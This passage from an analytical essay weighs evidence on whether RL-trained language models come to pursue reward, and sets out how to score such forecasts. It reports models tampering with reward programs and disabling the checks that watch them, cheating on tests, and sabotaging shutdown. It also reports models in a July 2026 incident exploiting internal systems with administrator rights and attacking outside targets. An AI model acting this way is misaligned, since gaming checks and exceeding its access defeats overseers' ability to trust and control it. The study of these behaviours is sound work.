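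METR found a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. This one result is compatible with a rising trend but doesn't establish one. Rogero's comparison doesn't include *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises, but that more capable models did not try more often. It thinks the details of training matter as well as capability.

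| Source | What it measures | Do abler models do it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Points lost without access to known solutions | Yes for newer Claude models, no for GPT models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally, but newer Claude models do it less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | No, less |
| METR | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies | One new model has the highest rate so far |
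| AISI | Going outside the rules of a cybersecurity exercise | No clear trend |

A scorer shouldn't just count how many of the five sources fall on each side, because they define cheating differently, cover different models, and rank capability in different ways. Even a single source can contain fewer independent results than it appears to. Jain's largest table has 18 rows but only six models, most of them at several levels of effort, so a trend across the rows rests on six models from three companies.

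A comparison of closely related models would be more informative, and *EvalSafetyGap* mentions one. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests reinforcement learning can increase cheating, but the evidence comes from one family of models on one set of tasks. Saying only that R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often would be accurate, but it would make the problem sound much worse than it is.

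### The comparison with ape language

A dispute about research on whether AIs scheme against their developers also centred on selection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Early ape research produced striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive combinations of signs without working out how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace had hoped for the opposite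 result, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having unclear theories, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In one anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online to solve a visual puzzle and falsely told him it was blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

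They also object to a study of models that played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, and they accept this as good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and these may simply have been bad.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies replied that much of the criticism was fair. A claim that a model is likely to do something needs controls and repeatable measurements. But a single demonstration can prove that a model is capable of something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. And one failure found through a deliberate search is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules.

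The researcher was less sympathetic on other points. Summerfield and colleagues had written that the researchers behind a well-known blackmail experiment "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario pushed the model toward blackmail. The researcher answered that the artificial set-up had been prominent from the start. The researcher also defended words such as "belief" and "goal" as the clearest way to describe what models do, and suggested that the early ape research may have been better than its reputation.

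The two sides largely agree about anecdotes. The criticism applies when someone treats a demonstration as evidence of a rate, and the reply is right that demonstrations have other uses. Neither side thinks the question of whether models scheme is settled, since Summerfield and colleagues say that future models may well do so. But their complaint about missing controls is harder to answer for the studies that did report rates. Suppose a model sabotages its own shutdown in 10% of runs after researchers tell it to reach its goal at all costs. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often the model ignores an equally strong instruction about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

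### An early review

Hadshar's 2023 review was an early attempt to weigh the whole record. It combined the published literature, interviews with six researchers, and a new database of evidence. It rated the evidence for specification gaming as strong. It found sparse evidence, open to interpretation, for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. It found no public example of an AI seeking power for misaligned ends. Hadshar concluded that the evidence for existential risk was concerning but inconclusive.

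Rating each claim separately was a good decision because it kept the many examples of specification gaming from being used as evidence of power-seeking. Hadshar also acknowledged that the review interviewed few people, none of them sceptical of existential risk. But the database draws heavily on Krakovna's list, so citing the two as independent collections counts many examples twice. Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate.

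Hadshar also had to classify ambiguous cases. When a language model makes something up, it may be exploiting a flaw in its training objective or it may lack the answer. Hadshar noted that the classification is a matter of judgement. A scorer could give such cases to graders who don't know which classification helps the argument, and report the result with and without the cases they disagree on.

### Counting good behaviour that everyone expected

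Critics of the argument can mislead by inflating the denominator, just as defenders can by leaving it out. Suppose a critic reports that a model never cheated in a million conversations, but cheating could have raised its score in only 200 of them. The relevant denominator is 200, because the argument predicts good behaviour in the rest too. A model that cheats at 1.5% of its opportunities would have about a one in twenty chance of never cheating in 200, so the record doesn't rule out a rate that high.

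The larger denominator is appropriate for estimating how often users run into cheating. Rogero cites a study in which the research organization Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions included a severe case. That rate helps someone decide whether to trust a coding assistant, but it would underestimate how often the assistant misbehaves when it has something to gain.

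The lack of power-seeking examples in Hadshar's review needs the same care. Hadshar pointed out that systems may need more general ability, or more consistent goals, before they seek power. If so, the prediction didn't imply that examples would appear by 2023, and their absence then isn't evidence against it. But a defender who gives this explanation can't also present the chatbots of 2023 as early confirmation.

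METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol raises a harder problem. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. This is consistent, and METR said it in advance. But if a scorer counted frequent cheating as evidence for the argument and rare cheating as evidence of concealment, no result could count against the argument. Planted shortcuts that record their own use, like those in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, would help because they don't depend on what a model admits. If models cheated less on such tests, it would be harder to attribute the change to concealment, unless they had recognized the shortcuts as a trap.

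## Calculating the score

The right calculation depends on what the forecaster wrote down. A scorer can grade probabilities directly, but most claims about AI come without them. For those claims, the scorer can assess how much the claim ruled out or compare it with a rival claim.

| What is on record | Method | What the scorer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for events with a clear outcome | Brier or logarithmic score | Someone else's forecasts on the same questions |
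| A predicted value or range, with no probability | Corroboration index | The range of results that seemed possible beforehand |
| Two rival theories and a set of results | Sum of log likelihood ratios | The probability of each result under each theory |

### Stated probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better in both cases.

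Suppose two people forecast whether a model will tamper with its grader during a test. One gives a probability of 90% and the other 30%, and the model doesn't tamper. Their Brier scores are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.3² = 0.09. They gave probabilities of 10% and 70% to what actually happened, so their logarithmic scores are −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 and −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that two big public forecasting sites use different rules, Good Judgment Open the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. It also warns that some papers treat higher scores as better and others lower. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and puts a minus sign in front of the total, so the 90% forecaster would get a Brier score of −1.62. Anyone comparing scores from two places should check which version each used.

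Both rules are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, this means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and only by doing so. The proof for the Brier score is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

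The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term is smallest when q = p, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 90%.

Some reasonable-looking rules instead encourage forecasters to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. With the logarithmic score, stating q when you believe p adds an expected penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which is zero only when q = p. Researchers use the same quantity to measure how far training has moved a model.

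The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If two events fail to happen after forecasts of 99% and 99.9%, the Brier scores are 0.98 and just under 1.00, while the logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A failed forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later forecasts can offset. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the dispute is about whether something has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, and the Brier score is better when a single reckless forecast shouldn't decide the comparison.

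Neither score means much without a comparison. A forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.05 on events with a 95% chance, so forecasters can look good by choosing easy questions. Telling two forecasters apart also takes many questions. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 50%. They need to answer about 84 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error. I doubt anyone has published that many scorable forecasts about reward-seeking.

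The problem is worse for rare events. Christiano's September forecast gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year. If the year passes without one, his logarithmic score will be 0.04, and a sceptic who said 0.1% will get 0.001. At that rate it would take nearly 60 uneventful years to favour the sceptic by ten to one. (If control is lost, updating the scores will not be anyone's priority.)

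### Predictions without a probability

The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed an index in 1990 for theories that predict a value or a range. Two years later Meehl, in *Cliometric Metatheory*, restated the formula, which in plain notation is:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

S is the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*. I is the width of the range that the prediction allows. D is the distance from the observed result to the nearest edge of the allowed range, or zero if the result falls inside. The first bracket is the share of possible results that the prediction ruled out, and the second measures how close the prediction came to the observed result.

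Meehl thought that a theory earns credit by predicting things that would be a strange coincidence if the theory were false. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of his 1990 paper, repeats his example of a weather theory. Nobody is impressed if the theory correctly predicts rain at some point in April. People would be more impressed if it named the five rainy days, and more still if it gave the rainfall on each.

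For example, the share of choices in which a model favours reward over what its users want could be anything from 0 to 100%. A prediction of 70 to 100% rules out 0.7 of that range. If the result is 85%, the prediction is correct and its index is 0.7. A prediction of "more than zero" would also be correct, but it rules out almost nothing and so scores close to zero. The low score seems right, because almost any behaviour will turn up at least once with enough runs. Meehl had met the same problem in psychology. Men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, so a theory that predicted "some difference" on a randomly chosen item would have been right 92% of the time.

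Meehl averaged the index over all of a theory's tests. This has an advantage over counting hits, because a defender who pads the record with trivial successes lowers the average. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, adds that one can also report the number of tests and the spread of the scores.

Wrong predictions also earn credit, which is a problem. In this table, a defender predicts a share of 70 to 100%, and a critic predicts at most 70%.

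| Observed share | Defender's index | Critic's index | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.26 | Defender |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.30 | Critic |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.30 | Critic |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.30 | Critic |

For any result between about 13% and 70%, the defender is wrong and still gets the higher score. Meehl intended something like this. In the summary's version, a correlation can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory predicts that it will be positive, another predicts 0.1 to 0.3, and the result is 0.4. The vague theory is right and scores 0.5, but the precise theory, which just misses, scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Meehl thought scientific theories were almost always false in some detail, so he wanted to know which ones came close enough to be worth developing. That is a sensible aim for a research programme, but a scorer who has agreed on a threshold with both sides can't give a wrong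 prediction a higher score than a right one.

The index also rewards bluffing. Suppose every result from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to me. If I predict exactly 50%, I rule out every other value and can't be more than 50 points off, so my index will be at least 0.5 and will average 0.75. If I widen the prediction to 35–65%, I'm right more often, but my average falls to 0.61. So a forecaster who knows nothing does best by claiming perfect precision, which a proper scoring rule prevents. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, simulated the index and found that precision affected it far more than accuracy did.

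A third difficulty is choosing S. If earlier models all favoured reward in fewer than 20% of choices, a scorer might set the range at 0 to 20%. A correct prediction of 10 to 20% would then score 0.5, or 0.9 if the scorer had used the full range. Both ranges are defensible, so the scorer should choose one before seeing the result.

For predictions about the shape of a curve, Meehl suggested surveying the field to see how often each shape occurs. If eight in ten published curves of cheating against training time rise, then predicting that the next one will rise rules out only two in ten.

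I would use the index only after recording whether each prediction was a hit or a miss, and mainly to compare how bold the hits were. For a miss, the useful number is the size of the error.

### Adding up the evidence for rival theories

When both sides have said how probable each result would be if they were right, the scorer can compare the theories directly, using the likelihood ratio of each result. Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so it is easier to add their logarithms:

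log odds afterwards = log odds beforehand + sum of log likelihood ratios

Suppose three independent results have ratios of 3.75, 0.5 and 1.1. Their natural logarithms are 1.32, −0.69 and 0.10, which add up to about 0.72. That gives a combined ratio of about 2.1, enough to move someone from 50% to 67%. The logs also show how much each result matters. The third adds almost nothing, and a defender would need about fourteen results like it to equal the first.

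If each theory's probabilities count as its forecasts, the sum of the log likelihood ratios equals the difference between the two theories' total logarithmic scores. A theory that spreads its probability over every possible result will therefore score lower than one that correctly concentrates it, so vagueness needs no separate penalty.

The method fails if a defender refuses to give probabilities, or if a scorer makes them up afterwards. A scorer who has to supply them should try a generous set and a harsh set, and report both totals.

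### Thousands of runs, few observations

Adding the logs is correct only if the results are independent once we assume a given theory is true. Repeated runs of one experiment usually aren't independent, because they share a prompt, a task and a model, and a quirk in any of these affects every run.

Let m be the number of runs in each setup, and let ρ be the share of the total variation that comes from differences between setups. For estimating the average rate across all such setups, the runs from one setup are worth only this many independent observations:

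m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, ten runs in one setup are worth 3.6 independent observations, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a thousand are worth 4.98. No number of runs in one setup is worth more than 1/ρ, or 5. A researcher who can make a hundred runs would do much better to make ten in each of ten setups, which are worth about 36.

In practice ρ can be much larger. If the two sets of impossible tasks on which GPT-5 cheated 76% and 2.9% of the time are typical, differences between sets account for about 56% of the variation. However many times GPT-5 attempts the tasks, the two sets together are then worth fewer than four independent observations about how often it cheats on impossible tasks in general. (For the narrower question of how often it cheats on those particular tasks, every run still counts.)

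Treating runs of the same task as independent can produce absurd confidence. Suppose one theory predicts that models cheat 20% of the time on average, another predicts 10%, and a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs of one task. If the runs were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 19 billion billion to one in favor of the first theory. But if rates vary as widely between tasks as GPT-5's did, a 20% rate on one task is unsurprising under either theory. If, say, the chance that a randomly chosen task has a rate near 20% is 12% under the first theory and 10% under the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

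So a scorer should normally enter one likelihood ratio for each setup, and use the separate runs only to estimate that setup's rate. The same applies to several models trained from one base model, or several papers that use one benchmark. If it's unclear whether two results are independent, the scorer can calculate the total twice, counting them separately and then as one. A conclusion that holds only when they're counted separately is not yet well supported.

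Meehl suggested counting how many different kinds of experiment a theory makes predictions about. He said we might be more impressed by predictions spread evenly over a dozen areas than by predictions that mostly concern one. A defender of an optimization-limit argument who has been right about coding tasks a hundred times would gain more from one correct forecast about a different area, such as negotiation, than from another about coding.

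### Predictions that are still open

Some predictions will be unresolved whenever the scorer calculates the score, and leaving them out biases the result. Suppose someone forecasts that ten events each have a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, three have happened. The other seven can't fail until the end of 2030, so counting only resolved predictions would give three out of three. Counting the seven open ones as misses would give three out of ten, which is also misleading.

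If a patient is still alive when a five-year trial ends, medical researchers record that the patient survived more than five years, which statisticians call a "censored" observation. A scorer can treat "not yet" the same way, as a partial observation. If the forecaster had given each of the ten events a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027, we should have expected 2.5 of them by then, so three is about right.

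The partial observation has its own likelihood ratio for comparing rival theories. Suppose a defender gives a 30% chance that models will favour reward in most test cases by the time developers use ten times today's computing power, and a 60% chance by a hundred times, while a critic gives 2% and 4%. This table shows what to enter if the behaviour doesn't appear.

| Computing power reached | Defender's chance of no behaviour in this stage | Critic's chance | Log likelihood ratio |
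|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | 0.70 | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| A hundred times today's | 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 | 0.96/0.98 = 0.98 | −0.54 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.96 | −0.88 |

The division in the second row prevents double counting. By the time developers reach a hundred times today's computing power, the scorer has already penalised the defender for the behaviour's absence at ten times, so the new penalty should cover only the stage since then. The total is the same as if the scorer had waited and calculated the penalty once.

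If the defender gave only a single deadline, the scorer has no interim probability to use. The scorer should then keep the prediction on the list as open, with its date, and can report the best and worst possible final results. In the example of the ten forecasts, those would be ten hits and three hits. The same applies to the Brier score and Meehl's index, neither of which can be calculated until there is an outcome.

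Comparing hit rates is meaningless for predictions without a deadline, such as Turner's about reward optimizers, because his can only be refuted and a defender's opposite prediction can only be confirmed. The scorer could instead ask Turner and the defender each for the probability that a qualifying report appears in a given year, and score those answers.

### Repairing a theory after a miss

A failed prediction rarely contradicts only the theory being tested. In Meehl's account, an experiment tests the theory together with assumptions about the instruments, the experimental conditions, the other theories used, and the absence of outside influences. If a defender predicts that a model's preference for its grader will grow with training and it doesn't, the theory may be wrong, the test may have been too insensitive, or the model may never have believed the documents it read.

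The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed an account of when it is reasonable to blame something other than the theory when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes it as a radical revision of Popper's test for what counts as science. Lakatos distinguished a theory's hard core, which its supporters won't give up, from a protective belt of assumptions they are willing to change. In an extract from his work in *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new version of a theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content", meaning that it predicts something the old version didn't and some of those new predictions turn out to be true.

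Suppose the preference for the grader stays flat, and the defender replies that the model was not yet near the limit. This explains the result but predicts nothing new, unless the defender also states a value at which the model would count as near the limit. A better explanation would be that the model noticed that researchers had implanted its beliefs and hid its preference. It predicts that the preference should reappear if researchers make the implanted beliefs harder to notice, which they can try. If they do and the preference is still flat, this explanation has failed too.

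Critics' repairs can also be good or bad. Blaming stories about AI for every case of reward-seeking predicts nothing new. Turner's version meets Lakatos's standard because it makes a new prediction about models trained without such stories, but it gets no credit until someone trains such a model.

In either case, the old version's score still counts. If a defender gave an 80% chance that a preference would grow and it stayed flat, the Brier score of 0.64 remains in the record, and the repaired theory starts again with a new forecast. The repaired theory gets no credit for explaining the flat result, because its author built it to do that. The scorer should also count the repairs. If each repair has a 20% chance of passing its next test by luck, a defender who tries three has a 49% chance that at least one passes.

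Meehl said this sort of defence is worth the trouble only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful or nearly successful risky predictions. An astronomer whose theory has predicted hundreds of eclipses to the second can reasonably blame the clock for one failure. Most optimization-limit arguments have a much weaker record, because their best-known successes are cases of specification gaming that their rivals also expected. Meehl declined to give strict rules for which assumption to change. There is also no agreed number of failures after which a defender has to give up, but others can use the ledger to see how many there have been.

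### Short-run accuracy and distant questions

A good score would be much more useful if we could use it to decide whom to trust on questions that nobody can score for decades. The best evidence so far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results by subject.

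Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, general knowledge, and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
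| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These four questions aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that affected all four. The combined ratio in the experts' favour is about 65 to 1 if we treat them as independent yes-or-no questions, but more like 3 to 1 if they amount to one observation. At 3 to 1, the experts still did better, but not by enough to settle anything about extinction.

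The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

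Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but there was no good evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. A scorecard for an optimization-limit argument should include these baselines. If last year's cheating rate predicts this year's as well as the argument does, the argument should get little credit for its prediction.

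The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The comparison would probably have revealed a strong relationship, but it could have missed a weak one, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 among 169 people.

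So far, neither the worried nor the unworried can point to their forecasting record as a reason to believe them about 2100, though accuracy may still matter to long-term judgement. They also barely changed each other's minds during four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

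Some of the tournament's organizers foresaw this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to extend such track records to distant questions.

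The distance matters less for some claims than for others. If a defender has accurately forecast how often models favour their graders at two, four and eight times today's computing power, we have some reason to trust the forecast for sixteen times, since the behaviour and the test are the same. That record gives much less support to the forecast that such models will one day seize control of their reward, which involves a different behaviour in a very different situation.

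The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters put it at 1%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. The institute also plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years have different views on extinction from everyone else.

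## A worked scorecard: do models trained by reinforcement learning come to pursue reward?

According to the three-step argument, enough training yields a system that pursues reward. Its defenders didn't assign probabilities to this conclusion, so the appropriate way to score it is to add up log likelihood ratios against a rival theory. "Pursues reward" covers at least three claims, and each needs its own rival theory and its own definition of a failed prediction.

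| Claim | What counts as a miss | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models tamper with their reward when they can | A model with an easy opportunity tampers in fewer than 1% of trials | Models tamper only where training has rewarded tampering or something close to it |
| Models increasingly follow the grader against their developers as training goes on | The average grader gap stays flat or falls | Training makes models more skilled without changing whom they side with |
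| Models exploit badly specified tests more after reinforcement learning | The rate doesn't rise | Models repeat tricks that scored well, whatever they believe about reward |

All three rivals are versions of Turner's position, which we call the habit view. It holds that training strengthens whatever scored well, and that reward itself does not guide the trained model. The reward view holds that beliefs about reward do guide the model, across many kinds of task. Both views predict that the claim about badly specified tests is true, so confirming it will be little evidence for the reward view over the habit view.

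These definitions date from December 2026, when most of the results were already known, so they deserve less trust than definitions that both sides had accepted in 2022. This is one reason to give each piece of evidence a range of likelihood ratios.

### From flattery to tampering

The best-known test of tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether a model that learns minor specification gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They started with a version of Claude 2 that had no training in honesty or harmlessness, and put it through a sequence of environments in which the misbehaviour became steadily more serious. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the sequence for OpenAI's models, with philosophy in place of politics at the start, and describe it task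 by task:

1. **Political sycophancy.** A user describes their politics and asks a political question. The model earns reward for agreeing with them.
2. **Flattery.** A user who hopes to study for a doctorate in English asks the model to find and rate their poems, which are bad. A generous rating earns reward.
3. **A checklist, with a nudge.** A user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive training run. Some of the model's own items were not, but it earns reward for claiming that they were. A comment in the file warns that the user will check, which gives the model a reason to alter the list as well.
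4. **A checklist, without the nudge.** The task is the same, but the comment is missing.
5. **Reward tampering.** A user asks how many rounds of training have taken place, and no file contains the answer. The folder does contain the program that computes the model's reward, and a second program that checks whether anyone has changed it.

Denison and colleagues trained the model on the first four environments and used the fifth only for testing. After training on all four, the model edited the reward program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In 7 of those 45, it also edited the checking program so that the change would go unnoticed. The original model never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early environments made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

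Turner cites the study in support of his view and says that Claude modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The 33,000 is a fair rounding, but the 8 is wrong. After training in all four environments, the model modified the function 45 times. In 7 of those cases it also disabled the check, which is the count closest to Turner's. The true rate of modification is nearly six times the one he gives, though still very low.

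The test has obvious weaknesses. It used only one tampering environment, whose reward program returned the same number whatever the model did, which a helpful programmer might take for a bug. In online discussion of the paper, one commenter judged that perhaps a quarter to a half of the cases were really malign, which would lower the rate to between 0.03% and 0.07%.

### One rate, two readings

Luck can't explain the difference between the two models. If the training had made no difference, the chance of all 45 cases coming from the trained model would be about 1 in 10²⁷. Readers still drew opposite conclusions from the result.

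On the alarming reading, a model generalized from flattery to rewriting its own reward, without ever being rewarded for it. One commenter argued that the exact rate hardly matters once it is high enough for the behaviour to turn up in training, and suggested a threshold of around one in a million. At a rate of 0.14%, a million training episodes with the same opportunity would produce about 1,400 cases of tampering, including about 200 in which the model also disabled the check. Training would reward all of them, and tampering would become more common. Denison and colleagues didn't train on the last environment, so they didn't test this. But IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a similar case, in which models that could grade their own work found the exploit by chance, earned reward for it, and came to use it more.

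The reassuring reading is that a model that had been rewarded for a series of deceptions, and could see the program that set its reward, left that program alone more than 99.8% of the time. Turner thinks his theory predicted this. Another commenter, who disputed the one-in-a-million threshold, called the paper a tiny update toward optimism. Even the commenter who had proposed the threshold didn't update much, because they doubted that developers would be careless enough to leave a model's reward program within its reach.

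These readings answer different questions, so both could be right. The alarming one is about whether training would pick up tampering and amplify it, and the habit view agrees that it would. The reassuring one is about whether the model already wanted reward. To make the result a test, the alarmed reader would have had to say beforehand what a rate of zero would have meant. The reassured reader would have had to name a rate high enough to change their mind. With invented probabilities, their statements might have looked like this:

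| Rate of tampering after training | If the model pursues reward | If gaming habits spread a little | If habits don't spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.003% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.003% to 1% | 25% | 60% | 9% |
| Above 1% | 65% | 10% | 1% |

The actual result, 0.14%, falls in the middle row. It favours the reward view over the hypothesis that habits don't spread by 25 to 9, or about 2.8. But it counts against the reward view when the rival hypothesis is that habits spread a little, because the ratio is then 25 to 60, or about 0.4. Whether the result supports the reward view therefore depends on the rival chosen. If we split the habit view evenly between these two hypotheses, the ratio is about 0.7.

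The result is a miss by the definition at the start, because the rate is below 1%. A threshold of 0.1% would have made it a hit, which is a good reason to rely on the ratios more than on the labels.

### Later tests of tampering

McKee-Reid and colleagues first gave the tampering task to models that had not been through the sequence. They saw no tampering in 10,240 trials of GPT-4o mini, 1,024 of GPT-4o and 256 of o1-mini. Only the result for GPT-4o mini is very informative, because a model that tampered at Claude's rate of 0.14% would have a 24% chance of never tampering in 1,024 trials and a 70% chance in 256.

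McKee-Reid and colleagues then let models see their scores, reflect on them and try again. Some models then almost always falsified the checklist, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still never edited the reward program. Training GPT-4o mini on the sequence in the ordinary way didn't produce tampering either, though two of the three runs stopped early because the model had produced too few successful examples to train on. When they used reflection to find those examples, the model tampered in two of three runs, but very rarely. In one case it planned to "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". This roughly agrees with the 2024 result, but it is a small study of one model.

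In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) made tampering as easy as possible. "Wireheading" is an older name for tampering, from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from comparing its answer with the correct one.

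In their theory, if honest work earns at most r per step and awarding yourself full marks always earns 1, then each honest step gives up at least 1 − r in reward. The optimal policy therefore always awards itself full marks. When Llama was trained using its own grades as reward, the grade it gave its summaries rose to about 0.95 while their actual score stayed near 0.05. When reward came from outside, the actual score was about 0.20. The gap between grade and actual score was about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grade didn't affect reward, so a good part of the gap was ordinary overconfidence.

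Here a prediction from the optimum clearly came true after a modest amount of training, but the result is poor evidence about motives. A model can learn to write "1" after every answer without any concept of what the number is for, and the habit view predicts the same result. Mistral kept doing arithmetic fairly well while inflating its grades, so learning to tamper didn't always replace learning the task.

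Larger models sometimes tamper in more realistic settings. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which shortcuts were available but unnecessary, and sorted their exploits into six categories. One category, tampering, covers changes to the scoring code or to what it measures. For example, one model considered changing the number of iterations so that its program would appear to run faster. Tampering was the most common category for o3, which used some exploit in 11.8% of cases. Across all the models, the two most common categories were skipping required steps (31% of exploits) and finding leaked answers (24%), so tampering must account for less than 24%. Since models used exploits in 6.5% of runs, tampering occurred in less than about 1.6% of runs. Two Claude 4.5 models used no exploits on the standard tasks, though they used a few on harder versions.

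The highest rates come from models that had practised. Redwood used reinforcement learning to teach a version of gpt-oss-120b to change its test files, and the model also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. This is clearly tampering, and nobody had told the model about the trick. But Redwood deliberately filled its environments with loopholes and rewarded the model for finding them, so the habit view can easily explain this behaviour.

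The most dramatic incident is hard to score. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Before that, they had spent more than two months exploiting an internal OpenAI system, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator rights. The incident shows what models will do to get a better result. It is hard to score because they seem to have wanted the answers to a test, which is specification gaming, and because we have no count of the models that had the same chance and didn't take it. If their administrator rights would have let them rewrite their own rewards, the fact that they didn't would count against the reward view.

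### Evidence on graders and exploits

The main evidence that models increasingly side with their graders is the o3 experiment, which counts as a hit by the definition above. The gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 points early in training to 78 points late in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports simpler tests, in which the researchers stated the grader's preferences openly or left them for the model to find. In these tests, the early and late o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader about equally often, in 39–42% of transcripts, so the growth appears only with the more careful method.

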